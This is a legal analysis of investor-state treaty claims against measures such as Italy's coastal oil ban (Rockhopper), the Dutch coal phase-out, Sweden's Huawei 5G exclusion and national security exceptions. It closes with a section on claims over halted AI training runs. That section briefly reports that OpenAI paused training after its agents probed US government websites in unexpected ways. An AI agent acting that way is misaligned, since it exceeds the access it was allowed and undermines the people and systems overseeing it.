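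Most of this rule comes from the first Windstream award. Lone Pine's case did not test it, because Quebec never told the company to wait. The rule also depends partly on Windstream's contract. Canada pointed out that Ontario had cancelled every other application for offshore wind sites and kept only Windstream's on hold. A developer with only a pending application would have found it much harder to complain of contractual limbo. The contract resembles the kind of specific commitment the Methanex tribunal had in mind, but the Windstream tribunal did not treat it as a promise never to impose a moratorium.

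A government may be safer cancelling a project than keeping it alive out of caution. Ontario paid C$28 million after leaving Windstream's contract on hold, but when the IESO later terminated the same contract, it owed only the deposit. Ontario might have saved most of that money by ending the contract in 2012, although Windstream would probably have argued that the province was exploiting a delay it had caused. Cancellation has its own risk, because a permanent loss makes expropriation easier to prove. Haigh, an experienced arbitrator, dissented and would have made Quebec pay for such a loss.

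The second option that the first Windstream tribunal described did not require Ontario to resolve the science, so it was available even if research failed or took longer than expected. Ontario could have decided not to accept the risk, changed its regulations and ended the contract.

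## Coal and oil phase-outs in Europe

Rockhopper, a British oil company, won about €190 million from Italy in 2022 because the government had refused to let it produce oil near the coast. An ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 for a reason unrelated to that refusal, and Rockhopper has filed its claim again. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper challenged a Dutch law that gave their newest coal plants ten more years to burn coal instead of compensation, and neither claim reached an award. Critics of investment treaties say these cases might make governments hesitate to phase out fossil fuels, but the evidence that they do is patchy.

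### Italy's changing ban

The Ombrina Mare oil field lies less than seven kilometres off Abruzzo, on Italy's Adriatic coast. Italian law requires one permit to explore for oil and a separate concession to produce it. The company that Rockhopper later bought held an exploration permit from 2005, spent about €18 million exploring, and applied for a production concession in December 2008. Many local people opposed the project.

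In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Italy banned oil production within five nautical miles of its coast and both oil and gas production within twelve miles of protected areas. The law was unclear about how it applied to companies that had already found oil. Italy's Council of State advised in 2011 that an exploration permit gave its holder no right to a production concession. In 2012 a new government raised royalties and extended the ban to twelve miles along the whole coast, but exempted pending applications.

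The exemption revived the Ombrina Mare project and the protests against it. *On how the ECT fuels the fossil fuel economy* (Arcuri, 2023) reports that about 40,000 people demonstrated in Pescara in 2013. Rockhopper bought the applicant and its parent company in August 2014 for about €36 million. In 2015, ten regions asked for a referendum that would have ended the exemption. Parliament removed the exemption that December, which made most of the referendum questions unnecessary. The economic development ministry rejected Rockhopper's application on 29 January 2016.

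Italy had left the Energy Charter Treaty four weeks earlier. Ciarb's *Case note* explains that the treaty's sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, so Rockhopper could still file its claim in 2017.

### How an application became property

Rockhopper held no concession, but the tribunal found that a deadline in Italian law gave the company a right to receive one.

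On 7 August 2015 the environment ministry approved the project's environmental assessment. Under a 1994 decree, the economic development ministry "issues the decree for the award of the production concession" within fifteen days of receiving that approval. Rockhopper wrote to the ministry on 14 August, citing the decree, and calculated that the concession was due by 29 August. The tribunal agreed that from then on the company was no longer just hoping for a concession. When the ministry refused the application five months later, Rockhopper at once lost its entire interest in Ombrina Mare.

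Italy argued that later environmental legislation had repealed the 1994 decree, but testimony from its own witnesses, reproduced in ICSID's *Decision on Annulment* (2025), weakened this argument. The official in charge of the application said that Italy had never granted a concession within fifteen days and that doing so was impossible. A law professor acknowledged the time limit but thought it no longer applied, and said that a company facing delay could go to court. The tribunal concluded that the deadline was still law, even if Italy had never met it.

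Arcuri argues that the tribunal created a right that did not exist in Italian law. Officials usually have to decide an application by the deadline, but they are free to refuse it. The refusal letter also said that the ministry had still been examining documents about Rockhopper's technical and financial capacity, which the company had submitted only in mid-December. The tribunal answered that the August approval showed Rockhopper had passed all the necessary tests and only had to supply more information. One sentence in the 1994 decree gives the tribunal's view some support, since it directs the ministry to award the concession and does not mention refusing it. But the government had never followed that sentence in practice, and a great deal of money depended on it.

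The tribunal could easily find a total loss because it had defined the investment as a single right. Chemtura and Philip Morris, by contrast, had each kept a working business.

The tribunal did not rule on Rockhopper's claim of unfair and inequitable treatment because it had already found an unlawful expropriation. That claim would probably have failed. In *Individual Opinion by Professor Pierre-Marie Dupuy*, the arbitrator Italy appointed wrote that the company could not seriously claim a legitimate expectation of receiving the concession. No official had promised it one, and Rockhopper had bought into an area already off limits except for a precarious exemption. Dupuy still voted for the award because he thought the fifteen-day rule had settled the matter.

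### Why the police powers defence failed

Italy argued that it owed no compensation because a ban on drilling near the coast was ordinary environmental regulation, and it relied on the precautionary principle. The tribunal accepted that this principle could justify years of delay while officials studied the project. But it said the government could not "move the goalposts" by invoking precaution again on a new ground after the environment ministry had studied and approved the project.

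The Methanex, Chemtura and Philip Morris tribunals had deferred to governments whose officials or scientific sources supported the measure. In Rockhopper's case, the most recent official assessment supported the company. The tribunal also thought the refusal was more likely political, because parliament had wanted to avoid a referendum.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Rockhopper v. Italy and the Tension between ISDS and Climate Policy* objects that the project was politically contentious because of its environmental risks. The law's stated purpose was environmental protection. A government that bans an activity after protests about pollution is responding to both politics and the environment, and the first Windstream tribunal had accepted that a moratorium can have mixed motives. The article also criticises Italy for defending the ban only on local environmental grounds, although parliament had discussed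 the Paris climate agreement when it removed the exemption.

The tribunal's reasoning about precaution is persuasive when a ministry approves a project and then invents a new objection to it, but less so when a parliament intervenes. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted that parliament could choose to tolerate less nuclear risk after Fukushima without any new finding about German reactors. Italy's parliament could likewise decide that a risk its environment ministry considered acceptable was too high.

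Dupuy partly agreed. He had no doubt that Italy could change its law or that it had done so in the public interest. He thought this public purpose allowed Italy to take a company's existing right to produce oil but, unlike the Methanex tribunal, he did not think it removed the duty to compensate the company.

Rockhopper had argued that the refusal was an indirect expropriation, but the tribunal called it a direct one, although Italy had not acquired the oil field or given it to anyone else. During the annulment proceedings, Rockhopper's own lawyer suggested that the word "direct" might be a "labelling error". The label matters because states mostly use the police powers doctrine to distinguish regulation from indirect expropriation, and the outright seizure of a right is harder to describe as regulation.

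### Valuing a field that had never produced

The parties' valuations of Ombrina Mare differed by a factor of more than twenty. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*, the tribunal had three figures to consider:

- €275 million, from a discounted cash flow model that Rockhopper prepared for the arbitration
- €184 million, from Rockhopper's own valuation before it bought the project in 2014
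- €13 million, from Italy's market-based method, which relied mainly on the €36 million purchase price

The tribunal chose €184 million, an estimate Rockhopper had made when it wanted to buy the company cheaply and so had less reason to exaggerate than it did during the arbitration. It rejected Italy's figure because the 2014 price was for a speculative project, which in its view the August 2015 approval had turned into a legal entitlement. Buyers pay much less for a project that might never receive permission than for one that already has it.

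The award therefore depended on the fifteen-day rule in two ways. The rule gave Rockhopper a right that could be expropriated, and it removed the main risk that had kept the price low. Without the rule, the tribunal would have found it hard to avoid a discount for the chance that the concession would be refused. If a field is worth €184 million with a concession and has a 25% chance of getting one, the application is worth at most €46 million.

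Unless it had already assumed a low oil price, a valuation from before the purchase was also a doubtful guide to the field's value in 2016. The tribunal valued the investment as of January that year, when oil cost less than a third of what it had in mid-2014.

The Windstream tribunal had refused to use discounted cash flow because the wind farm was at too early a stage, and it awarded about 4% of the claim. Rockhopper received 67% of the value it claimed for its oil field, though the field had not begun commercial production either. Dupuy had some doubts about the method but accepted the result because he considered the figure modest. Italy also had to pay €6.7 million for decommissioning, £3.5 million towards Rockhopper's costs, and compound interest from January 2016.

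### The annulment and the second claim

Italy asked ICSID to annul the award in October 2022. It challenged the expropriation finding and the valuation, but its main argument concerned Charles Poncet, the arbitrator Rockhopper had appointed. Italian prosecutors had charged Poncet in the 1990s over his work as a lawyer on a case connected with the collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano. A court convicted him of two offences and an appeal court upheld a two-year sentence, but Italy's highest court annulled the convictions because the time limit for prosecution had expired. Poncet disclosed none of this when he joined the tribunal.

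Rockhopper said Italy had waived any objection, because the prosecution had taken place in Italian courts and the press had covered it. Italy said its lawyers had learned of the prosecution only from an anonymous message in September 2022, five weeks after the award.

The committee unanimously annulled the award on 2 June 2025 because the tribunal had not been properly constituted, according to *Insights from the Annulment for Improper Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal*, an article in the European Investment Law and Arbitration Review. An AI-generated summary of the case, *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*, reports that the committee thought an observer could reasonably doubt Poncet's independence from the state that had convicted him. It also reports that the committee did not examine Italy's objections to the expropriation finding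 or the valuation. The award no longer binds Italy, but nobody has ruled that its reasoning was wrong.

Rockhopper had bought insurance against annulment in October 2024. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that the policy entitled it to €31 million. Rockhopper had paid only a little more than that for the companies in 2014. After the annulment, it resubmitted the dispute to ICSID under the same treaty. IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026) reports that a new tribunal under Meg Kinnear, a former Secretary-General of ICSID, was in place by April 2026. It can reconsider the meaning of the fifteen-day rule and the value of the field.

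### Ten years instead of payment

The Dutch parliament passed a law in December 2019 that bans the use of coal to generate electricity. The law gave the country's five coal plants different deadlines. Vattenfall's Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop almost immediately, and the government paid €52.5 million for its closure. RWE's Amer plant had until the end of 2024. The three newest plants, including RWE's at Eemshaven and Uniper's at Maasvlakte, could burn coal until the end of 2029.

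The newest plants had opened only a few years earlier, and their owners had expected to run them for decades. The government offered no general compensation. It argued that the owners could earn back part of their investment during the transition period and could switch to another fuel, such as biomass, because the law banned only the use of coal.

A transition period can be worth a lot of money, since investors value early income more than late income. If a plant would earn the same profit every year for another 35 years, the first ten years make up about 58% of its present value at a discount rate of 8%, and about 47% at 5%. An owner who keeps half the value of a plant will find it hard to prove expropriation. But the transition period is worth much less if the plant makes little profit during it, for instance because carbon permits become more expensive. High carbon prices would also reduce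 the loss from closing in 2030, because the plant might have closed early anyway.

RWE and Uniper filed claims against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021 over its ban on coal-fired power. RWE asked for about €1.4 billion, and press reports put Uniper's claim at up to €1 billion. The companies also sued in the District Court of The Hague, which ruled against them on 30 November 2022. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but held that the state could impose it without compensation because the companies could have foreseen measures to reduce carbon emissions and had time to adapt.

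The Dutch approach resembles Germany's original nuclear phase-out, which also gave owners time to recover their investment. Germany faced legal claims when it later shortened that time. For its own coal phase-out, Germany agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion to close lignite plants and mines, and RWE waived its right to bring claims over the closures.

### How the Dutch claims ended

The Netherlands also took the dispute to court in Germany, the companies' home country. German law allows a party to ask a court to declare an arbitration inadmissible before the tribunal has formed. In 2022 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne declared both arbitrations inadmissible, relying on European rulings that investors from one EU state cannot use investment treaties to bring claims against another. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in July 2023. German courts cannot normally intervene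 in an ICSID arbitration, but the judges held that EU law took priority.

The German ruling did not bind the arbitrators, and the tribunal in Rockhopper's case had rejected a similar objection from Italy. But any award would have been very hard to enforce inside the EU, and RWE withdrew its claim later in 2023.

Uniper had given up its Dutch claim before the final German ruling. It nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia cut its gas deliveries, and the German government made withdrawal of the claim a condition of its rescue. Neither tribunal decided whether a ten-year transition satisfies the treaty. The Hague court's ruling is the best guide, although it applied European human rights law, which allows a state to pay less compensation than an investment treaty might require.

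### Estimates of what phase-outs could cost

Tienhaara and Thrasher (2022) warned in *Rockhopper victory over Italy using Energy Charter Treaty is bad news* that the award could have a chilling effect on climate policy around the world. Earlier that year, they and two colleagues had estimated in *Science* that governments could face up to $340 billion in claims if they cancelled oil and gas projects to limit global warming. They matched planned projects to the treaties that protected their owners and valued each project by its expected future profit. Projects without a final investment decision accounted for $60 billion to $234 billion, and projects already under development added $32 billion to $106 billion.

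The $340 billion figure is the total if governments cancel all of these projects and every protected owner sues and recovers the full expected profit. If investors instead won 29% of their claims and received 35% of the amount they asked for, in line with UNCTAD's averages for past cases, they would collect about $35 billion. That leaves out settlements and legal costs, and an owner with a signed concession might do better than average. The *Science* estimate leaves out coal. A 2020 study by Tienhaara and Lorenzo Cotula found that treaties with investor-state arbitration protected at least three quarters of the 257 foreign-owned coal plants it examined.

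A finance ministry might still worry about the larger number. It cannot know which claims will fail, and a single award the size of RWE's claim would be a serious expense for most countries.

### Whether governments hold back

New Zealand is the clearest example of delay. In 2013 its government announced plain packaging for cigarettes but said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Parliament passed the New Zealand law in September 2016, nine months after Philip Morris's treaty claim against Australia failed. The Australian law also faced a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but New Zealand did not wait for the 2018 ruling. This suggests that the treaty claim mattered more than the trade complaint, and that the threat of a claim delayed New Zealand's policy by several years but did not stop it.

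In 2017, France weakened a draft law that would have stopped oil and gas companies from renewing their production concessions. Vermilion, a Canadian oil company, had told the French Council of State, which reviews draft laws, that the draft would violate the Energy Charter Treaty. The final law allowed renewals until 2040, with some exceptions after that. But French constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights also protect property, so the government had reasons to change the draft even without the treaty. Canada may likewise have had other reasons to withdraw its restriction on Ethyl's fuel additive.

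Italy's 2012 exemption for pending applications may be another example. According to ICSID, an official report published with the law listed the risk of litigation by permit holders as one reason for the exemption. The government may have been thinking of Italian courts rather than arbitration. If it hoped to avoid a lawsuit, the exemption had the opposite effect, because it preserved the application that Rockhopper later sued over.

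Researchers who look beyond single cases have found less evidence of regulatory chill. In her 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Christine Côté compared countries' exposure to investment treaties with their health, safety and environmental regulation, and found no observable chill. Tarald Berge and Axel Berger (2021) studied environmental regulation in countries that had faced investor claims. They found signs of chill mainly in states with enough bureaucratic capacity to assess the legal risk and respond to it. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) concluded that Philip Morris's claims had slowed tobacco rules in countries the company had not sued, but only to a limited extent.

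Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott (2016) interviewed 51 people with inside knowledge of policymaking in Ontario, many of them current or former officials. They found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade and investment agreements. Interviews can reveal proposals that officials dropped before anyone outside government heard of them, but they depend on people's memories and cannot show how often such things happen elsewhere.

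The statistical studies can compare many countries, but they mostly count laws that governments adopted. They miss a ban that a minister abandons after talking privately with a lawyer, and they count France's weakened law as a new environmental law. Governments that regulate most actively may also attract the most claims, which can hide a chilling effect in the data. After a claim, a country might pass ten environmental laws a year when it would otherwise have passed twelve.

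Regulatory chill, even if proven, would not always be harmful. A lawyer's warning about arbitration may stop a minister from unfairly singling out one foreign company, but it may also delay a good, even-handed ban. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the government had planned and why it stopped, which cabinets usually keep secret.

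## Security bans on technology companies

In October 2020 Sweden barred its mobile operators from using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the central parts of their 5G networks. Huawei responded with a treaty claim, which was still pending in mid-2026. Tribunals have decided few disputes about national security, and the results have depended heavily on each treaty's wording. Two tribunals disagreed about the same cancelled satellite contract in India, while Colombia won a case in 2024 under a clause that let it judge for itself what its security required.

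### How Sweden excluded Huawei

Huawei opened its first European research centre near Stockholm in 2000 and later sold network equipment to all the large Swedish operators. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) gives the company's account of what followed.

In January 2020 Sweden amended its telecoms law to require the regulator, the Post and Telecom Agency (PTS), to consider national security when issuing radio licences and to consult the Security Police and the armed forces. PTS had advised against this change in 2019 because it preferred general security rules for the whole industry to conditions in individual licences. In May 2020, while preparing an auction of 5G frequencies, PTS told operators that the Security Police and the armed forces had not "at present" excluded any supplier. Net4Mobility, one of the operators, asked both again on 3 September and, by its own account, they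 answered that nothing had changed.

On 30 September the police and armed forces recommended excluding Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. The operators received their reports on 5 October and had four days to comment. Huawei complains that nobody showed it the reports or asked for its views. On 20 October PTS admitted four operators to the auction on condition that they install no Huawei or ZTE products in the central functions of their new networks. If they reused existing equipment for those functions, they had to remove the two companies' products by 1 January 2025. The licences run until the end of 2045.

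Huawei's Swedish subsidiary challenged the exclusion in court. A Stockholm court suspended it in November 2020, but an appeal court lifted the suspension five weeks later, and PTS held the auction in January 2021. The Stockholm court dismissed the case that June, and the appeal court upheld the ban a year later. By then the operators had chosen other suppliers, so even a victory would have come too late to win back much of the business.

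### A claim without a security clause

Huawei brought its claim under China's 1982 investment treaty with Sweden, the first that China signed. A 2004 protocol had added Sweden's consent to ICSID arbitration. Huawei alleges expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination in favour of Swedish companies. The treaty has no national treatment clause, so Huawei tries to invoke the one in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. It relies on a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles Chinese investors to treatment as good as Sweden gives investors from other countries.

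The company estimated that it would lose SEK 5.2 billion (about €520 million) in revenue between 2021 and 2025, and more over the rest of the licence period. Its actual loss would be smaller, because it would avoid the cost of making and installing the equipment.

The 1982 treaty has no modern security exception, so Sweden has to defend the ban as it would any other regulation. Like Uruguay, it can invoke the police powers doctrine, even though the treaty doesn't mention it. Protecting a phone network from spying and sabotage is clearly a public purpose. But the doctrine does not cover discriminatory measures, and the two companies PTS named are both Chinese.

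Sweden would naturally argue that Huawei was not in like circumstances with its Swedish competitor, Ericsson, because Huawei posed a different risk. Governments that exclude Huawei usually worry that China could compel it to help with espionage. If that is the concern, the company's nationality is part of the risk, and a tribunal can't easily separate a security measure from discrimination. Huawei also argues that the ban gave Ericsson an effective monopoly in its home country, but the source it cites is an announcement by two operators that they had chosen both Ericsson and Nokia, a Finnish company. Ericsson's own chief executive criticised the ban.

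Huawei's claim to legitimate expectations looks weak. In May 2020 the regulator, PTS, described the position "at present" and promised nothing about the future. It also made that statement to the operators, not to Huawei.

Huawei's complaint about procedure is stronger. Chemtura had been able to discuss the lindane review with its regulator, but Huawei says it learned of the allegations only when PTS announced its decision. Sweden can reply that Huawei then had a full hearing in the Swedish courts, and that the Chemtura tribunal judged the process as a whole. That reply is less persuasive if the key evidence was secret intelligence, because Huawei and the arbitrators could not test evidence they had not seen.

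Sweden would find it difficult to establish the defence of necessity under customary international law, which requires proof of a grave and imminent peril. Its telecoms regulator, PTS, wrote only that Huawei and ZTE products "may harm Sweden's security". Even so, *Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) reviewed earlier awards on security measures and predicted that Huawei would face an "uphill battle".

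### The Huawei arbitration so far

Sweden asked the tribunal to decide two objections before it heard the rest of the case. The first was that the treaty protected only investments that Chinese companies hold directly, and Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company. As evidence, Sweden pointed out that the treaty's definition of a Swedish investor includes companies with a "predominating Swedish interest", while the definition of a Chinese investor has no equivalent. The tribunal observed in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) that these definitions concern who counts as an investor, and that nothing in the text appeared to limit how an investor may hold its investment.

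Sweden's other objection was that Huawei never had a right to supply the 5G networks, because operators could not build them without a state licence. The tribunal thought it would have to examine Huawei's contracts and the Swedish rules to decide this, and then examine them again on the merits. Huawei's claim also covered older 4G equipment, fixed-line networks and future technologies, so a ruling on 5G rights might not end the case. The tribunal therefore refused to split the proceedings, but it did not reject either objection.

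The objection about 5G rights could still defeat much of Huawei's expropriation claim. Losing signed orders is a definite loss, but losing orders that a supplier only expected may not be enough, as Methanex found. Huawei says its subsidiary had long-term contracts with three operators, but as of April 2023 it had not yet submitted them to the tribunal. Sweden can also point to whatever business the subsidiary kept, including its research work, for which it had employed more than 300 engineers and consultants.

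In 2024 the European Commission applied to join the case as an outside party. Both sides relied on the EU's agreed 5G security guidelines, known as the toolbox. Huawei argued that Sweden had gone beyond their intended scope, and Sweden argued that it had followed them. The Commission had already taken Sweden's side in 2023, when it declared that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than other suppliers. The tribunal accepted that the Commission was not neutral but let it file 20 pages on the EU's security rules, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024).

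The tribunal did not let the European Commission explain how much discretion EU law gives member states over their own security. It held that international law, including the treaty, determined how much deference it owed Sweden. Sweden therefore can't win just by showing that the ban was lawful under EU law.

The tribunal held its hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) allowed each side up to 135,000 words of further argument and set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions on costs. A year later, no award had been published.

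Operators may also have claims, because they have to pay for new equipment. In June 2026 a court in Copenhagen ordered Denmark to pay about $12 million to TDC NET, a Danish operator that had used Huawei equipment since 2011. The court held that making the company remove the equipment went beyond regulation, according to *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026). TDC NET won under domestic law rather than a treaty. It had to remove equipment already in its network, which is a more definite loss than the future sales that make up much of Huawei's claim.

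### One satellite contract, two answers

In January 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease most of the capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. Devas planned to send video and internet data to phones and vehicles over a range of radio frequencies called the S-band. India's armed forces wanted the same frequencies.

In February 2011, after press reports that Devas had obtained the spectrum too cheaply, a cabinet committee decided that the government would no longer provide S-band capacity for Antrix's commercial customers. It cited the needs of defence and paramilitary forces, but also those of railways, public utilities and society in general. Antrix cancelled the contract within days.

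Devas shareholders then brought two separate claims over the same decision. Three Mauritian companies, which together owned 37.6% of Devas, claimed under India's treaty with Mauritius. Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, owned about a fifth and claimed under India's treaty with Germany. Both treaties had a security exception. The Mauritian treaty preserved India's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests", while the German one allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for that protection.

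In 2016 the tribunal in the Mauritian shareholders' case, usually known as *Devas*, held that India did not have to prove that it needed to cancel the contract, only that the cancellation was directed at protecting security. The tribunal said that arbitrators should be very reluctant to second-guess a state on such matters. But it did not accept that cancelling the contract to serve railways and public utilities had a security purpose.

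The majority therefore estimated, from the evidence about military needs, that India could reasonably have reserved up to 60% of the spectrum for essential security. It held that the exception covered this share and that India had expropriated the other 40%. David Haigh, who later dissented in Lone Pine's case, would have rejected the security defence entirely.

The tribunal applied the same split to compensation. In 2020 it valued Devas at $740 million. Forty per cent of this was $296 million, and the claimants' 37.6% share of that came to about $111.3 million, plus interest. Without the security exception, the same calculation would have given them about $278 million.

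The tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom* decided in 2017 that India could not use the exception at all. Under the German treaty, the tribunal had to determine whether the cancellation was mainly aimed at protecting essential security and was objectively required for that purpose. It also considered whether India had reasonable alternatives that conflicted less with its treaty obligations. It was willing to defer somewhat to India on these points, but India could not show that its military needs required cancelling the contract. The tribunal found that India had treated Deutsche Telekom unfairly and later awarded the company $93.3 million plus interest.

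The different wording explains much of the disagreement. "Directed to" is easier to satisfy than "necessary", because a government can direct a measure at a real security problem even if a milder one would have solved it. The tribunals also treated India's mix of military and civilian purposes differently. The *Devas* majority considered the military purpose separately and accepted it as a security justification, while the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal took the mix as a reason to doubt that the cancellation was necessary for security.

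Dividing the spectrum is appealing because it recognizes a military need without letting the state use a small one to hide a commercial decision. But the 60% figure is more a judgment than a measurement, and the approach worked only because spectrum can be divided. Deciding that 60% of a factory closure was for national security would be much harder.

### Who decides what is necessary

Neither Indian treaty had a self-judging security clause, which is one that lets the state itself decide what its security requires. Whether a clause is self-judging often depends on its wording. If it permits "necessary" measures, a tribunal decides whether they were necessary. If it permits measures that the state "considers necessary", the tribunal mainly has to decide whether the state honestly took that view.

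Suppose a government closes a foreign-owned port terminal after finding hidden cameras there. Under the first kind of clause, the owner can argue that removing the cameras would have been enough. Under the second, that argument matters only if it suggests the government's concern about spying was a pretext.

In 1986, the United States lost a case to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice. It had relied on a 1956 treaty that excepted "necessary" security measures, but the court held that it could assess their necessity itself. The court contrasted this clause with one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) that covers action a state "considers necessary". The United States adopted the GATT's wording in its later treaties.

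Some American agreements go further. A footnote to the security clause in the United States' trade agreement with Colombia provides that if a state invokes the exception in an investor's claim, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

Most investment treaties have no security exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* cites an UNCTAD database in which only 408 of 2,592 treaties, about 16%, contain one of any kind. Sweden's position is therefore more typical than Colombia's.

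### Seda v. Colombia

Angel Seda and other American investors were developing a luxury property project near Medellín. According to IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception*, an anti-money-laundering unit in the attorney general's office had confirmed that the land was free of legal claims. A convicted drug trafficker then alleged that cartels had extorted the land from him. Prosecutors seized the property and began forfeiture proceedings. The investors filed a treaty claim in January 2019.

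Colombia first mentioned national security in February 2022, in its last written submission before the main hearing. It acknowledged that it had identified the security concern only shortly before. The investors argued that a state cannot have considered a measure necessary for its security before it identified the threat. The ICSID tribunal rejected this argument because the security exception sets no time limit and its footnote refers to a state that invokes the exception during an arbitration.

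The investors had a good point, because the words "it considers necessary" suggest that somebody in the government held that view when it acted. If a state can first give its reason three years into an arbitration, its lawyers may have been the first to think of it.

Colombia argued that once it invoked the exception, the tribunal had no power to examine the matter. The United States, which took part as the other party to the agreement, supported this. It accepted that states must invoke the exception in good faith, but said that only the two governments could enforce that duty. An investor who suspected bad faith would have to ask its own government to raise it.

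The tribunal disagreed. It accepted that the clause lets a state decide for itself which measures are necessary, but held that states must use explicit language if they want to prevent any review. India and Singapore had done so in 2005, when they agreed that security decisions would be "non-justiciable" (not reviewable by any tribunal). Colombia had signed a similar declaration with India in 2009. The tribunal also reasoned that the footnote requires a tribunal to make a finding, so the exception can't apply automatically. For largely the same reasons, it held that the exception did not remove its jurisdiction.

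This reading gives the footnote little effect. A tribunal would have reviewed Colombia's good faith under the words "it considers necessary" alone, and the footnote seems to require a particular conclusion. But the ICSID tribunal was right that the United States and Colombia could have written "non-justiciable" if they meant it, as Colombia did with India. Minutes of the negotiations show that the American side told Colombia that courts could not review use of the exception. The tribunal took this as, at best, evidence of one country's intent.

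The investors also argued that the exception let Colombia keep its measures in place but did not excuse it from compensating them. The tribunal rejected this because the clause begins with the words "Nothing in this Agreement". A measure within the exception therefore does not breach the agreement, and without a breach the state owes no compensation.

To test Colombia's good faith, the tribunal asked whether there was a plausible link between the measure and the security interest behind it, a test it borrowed from World Trade Organization panels. It found such a link between forfeiting the property and fighting organised crime, drug trafficking and money laundering. In June 2024 it dismissed all the claims without deciding whether Colombia had treated the investors fairly. *Major Victory*, an announcement by Colombia's lawyers, Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes, describes the decision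 as unanimous.

A plausible link is easy to show. Colombia did not have to prove that the trafficker's story was true or that it needed this particular property to protect the country. A similar clause would probably cover a ban like Sweden's if the government could give a coherent account of the threat, even if its procedure was poor. The same law firm represents Huawei and argues that Sweden's security concerns are vague and unproven. These positions are consistent because Colombia had a self-judging clause and Sweden does not.

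*Seda* was the first known award on a security clause with the words "it considers necessary", and it does not bind other tribunals. The clause was unusually broad because it did not limit what counts as a security interest. The GATT's clause, which many treaties copy, covers only certain situations, such as trade in arms, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. As Wolters Kluwer notes, the award does not settle how a tribunal would read this narrower kind of clause.

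### Nexperia and Hikvision

Two newer disputes involve Chinese investors who already owned the businesses in question. Neither has produced an award.

Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to bar Nexperia for up to a year from moving assets or making major changes without permission. It feared that Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, who also ran Nexperia, was moving technology and production out of Europe. In early October a business court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives and placed almost all of Nexperia's shares under independent control.

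China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

Wingtech has notified the Netherlands of a dispute under the two countries' 2001 investment treaty, and press reports put the possible claim at up to $8 billion. The minister's order lasted about seven weeks, probably too short to count as expropriation by itself. Wingtech's more serious loss, control of the company, came through the court. Court decisions are hard to challenge under a treaty, as Philip Morris found in its case against Uruguay. The Netherlands can argue that the judges were dealing with alleged mismanagement, not national security, but Wingtech can reply that the minister and the court acted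 within days of each other and took control away from the same owner.

In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to close its Canadian business after a national security review. The government gave few details of the threat. Hikvision challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court.

Any treaty claim would fall under the 2012 investment agreement between Canada and China, which protects Canada much better than the 1982 treaty protects Sweden. The 2012 agreement has a self-judging security clause, although it covers only listed situations, as the GATT's does. An annex also excludes some decisions from arbitration, including whether Canada will "permit" an investment that is subject to a national security review. Canada can argue that closing Hikvision's business was such a decision. Hikvision can argue that the annex covers only the admission of new investments,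 because a business that has operated in Canada for years already has permission to be there.

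## Who could bring a claim over halted AI training

An American AI developer cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States for stopping its training runs, but some of its foreign shareholders might be able to. A developer that trains models in another country could have a claim against that country if a suitable treaty exists. There is no known award on either kind of claim.

### Orders and voluntary pauses

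A treaty claim needs a measure by a state, and the best-known training pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according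 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shareholders who lose money from these pauses have no complaint against a government, though they may have one against the company.

A law that forbids training runs above a certain size would be a state measure, and so would a regulator's order or the refusal of a training licence. Official requests are harder to classify. American trade agreements typically define a measure to include any law, regulation, procedure, requirement or practice. A request alone doesn't fit that definition well, though one backed by the threat of an order might count as a requirement.

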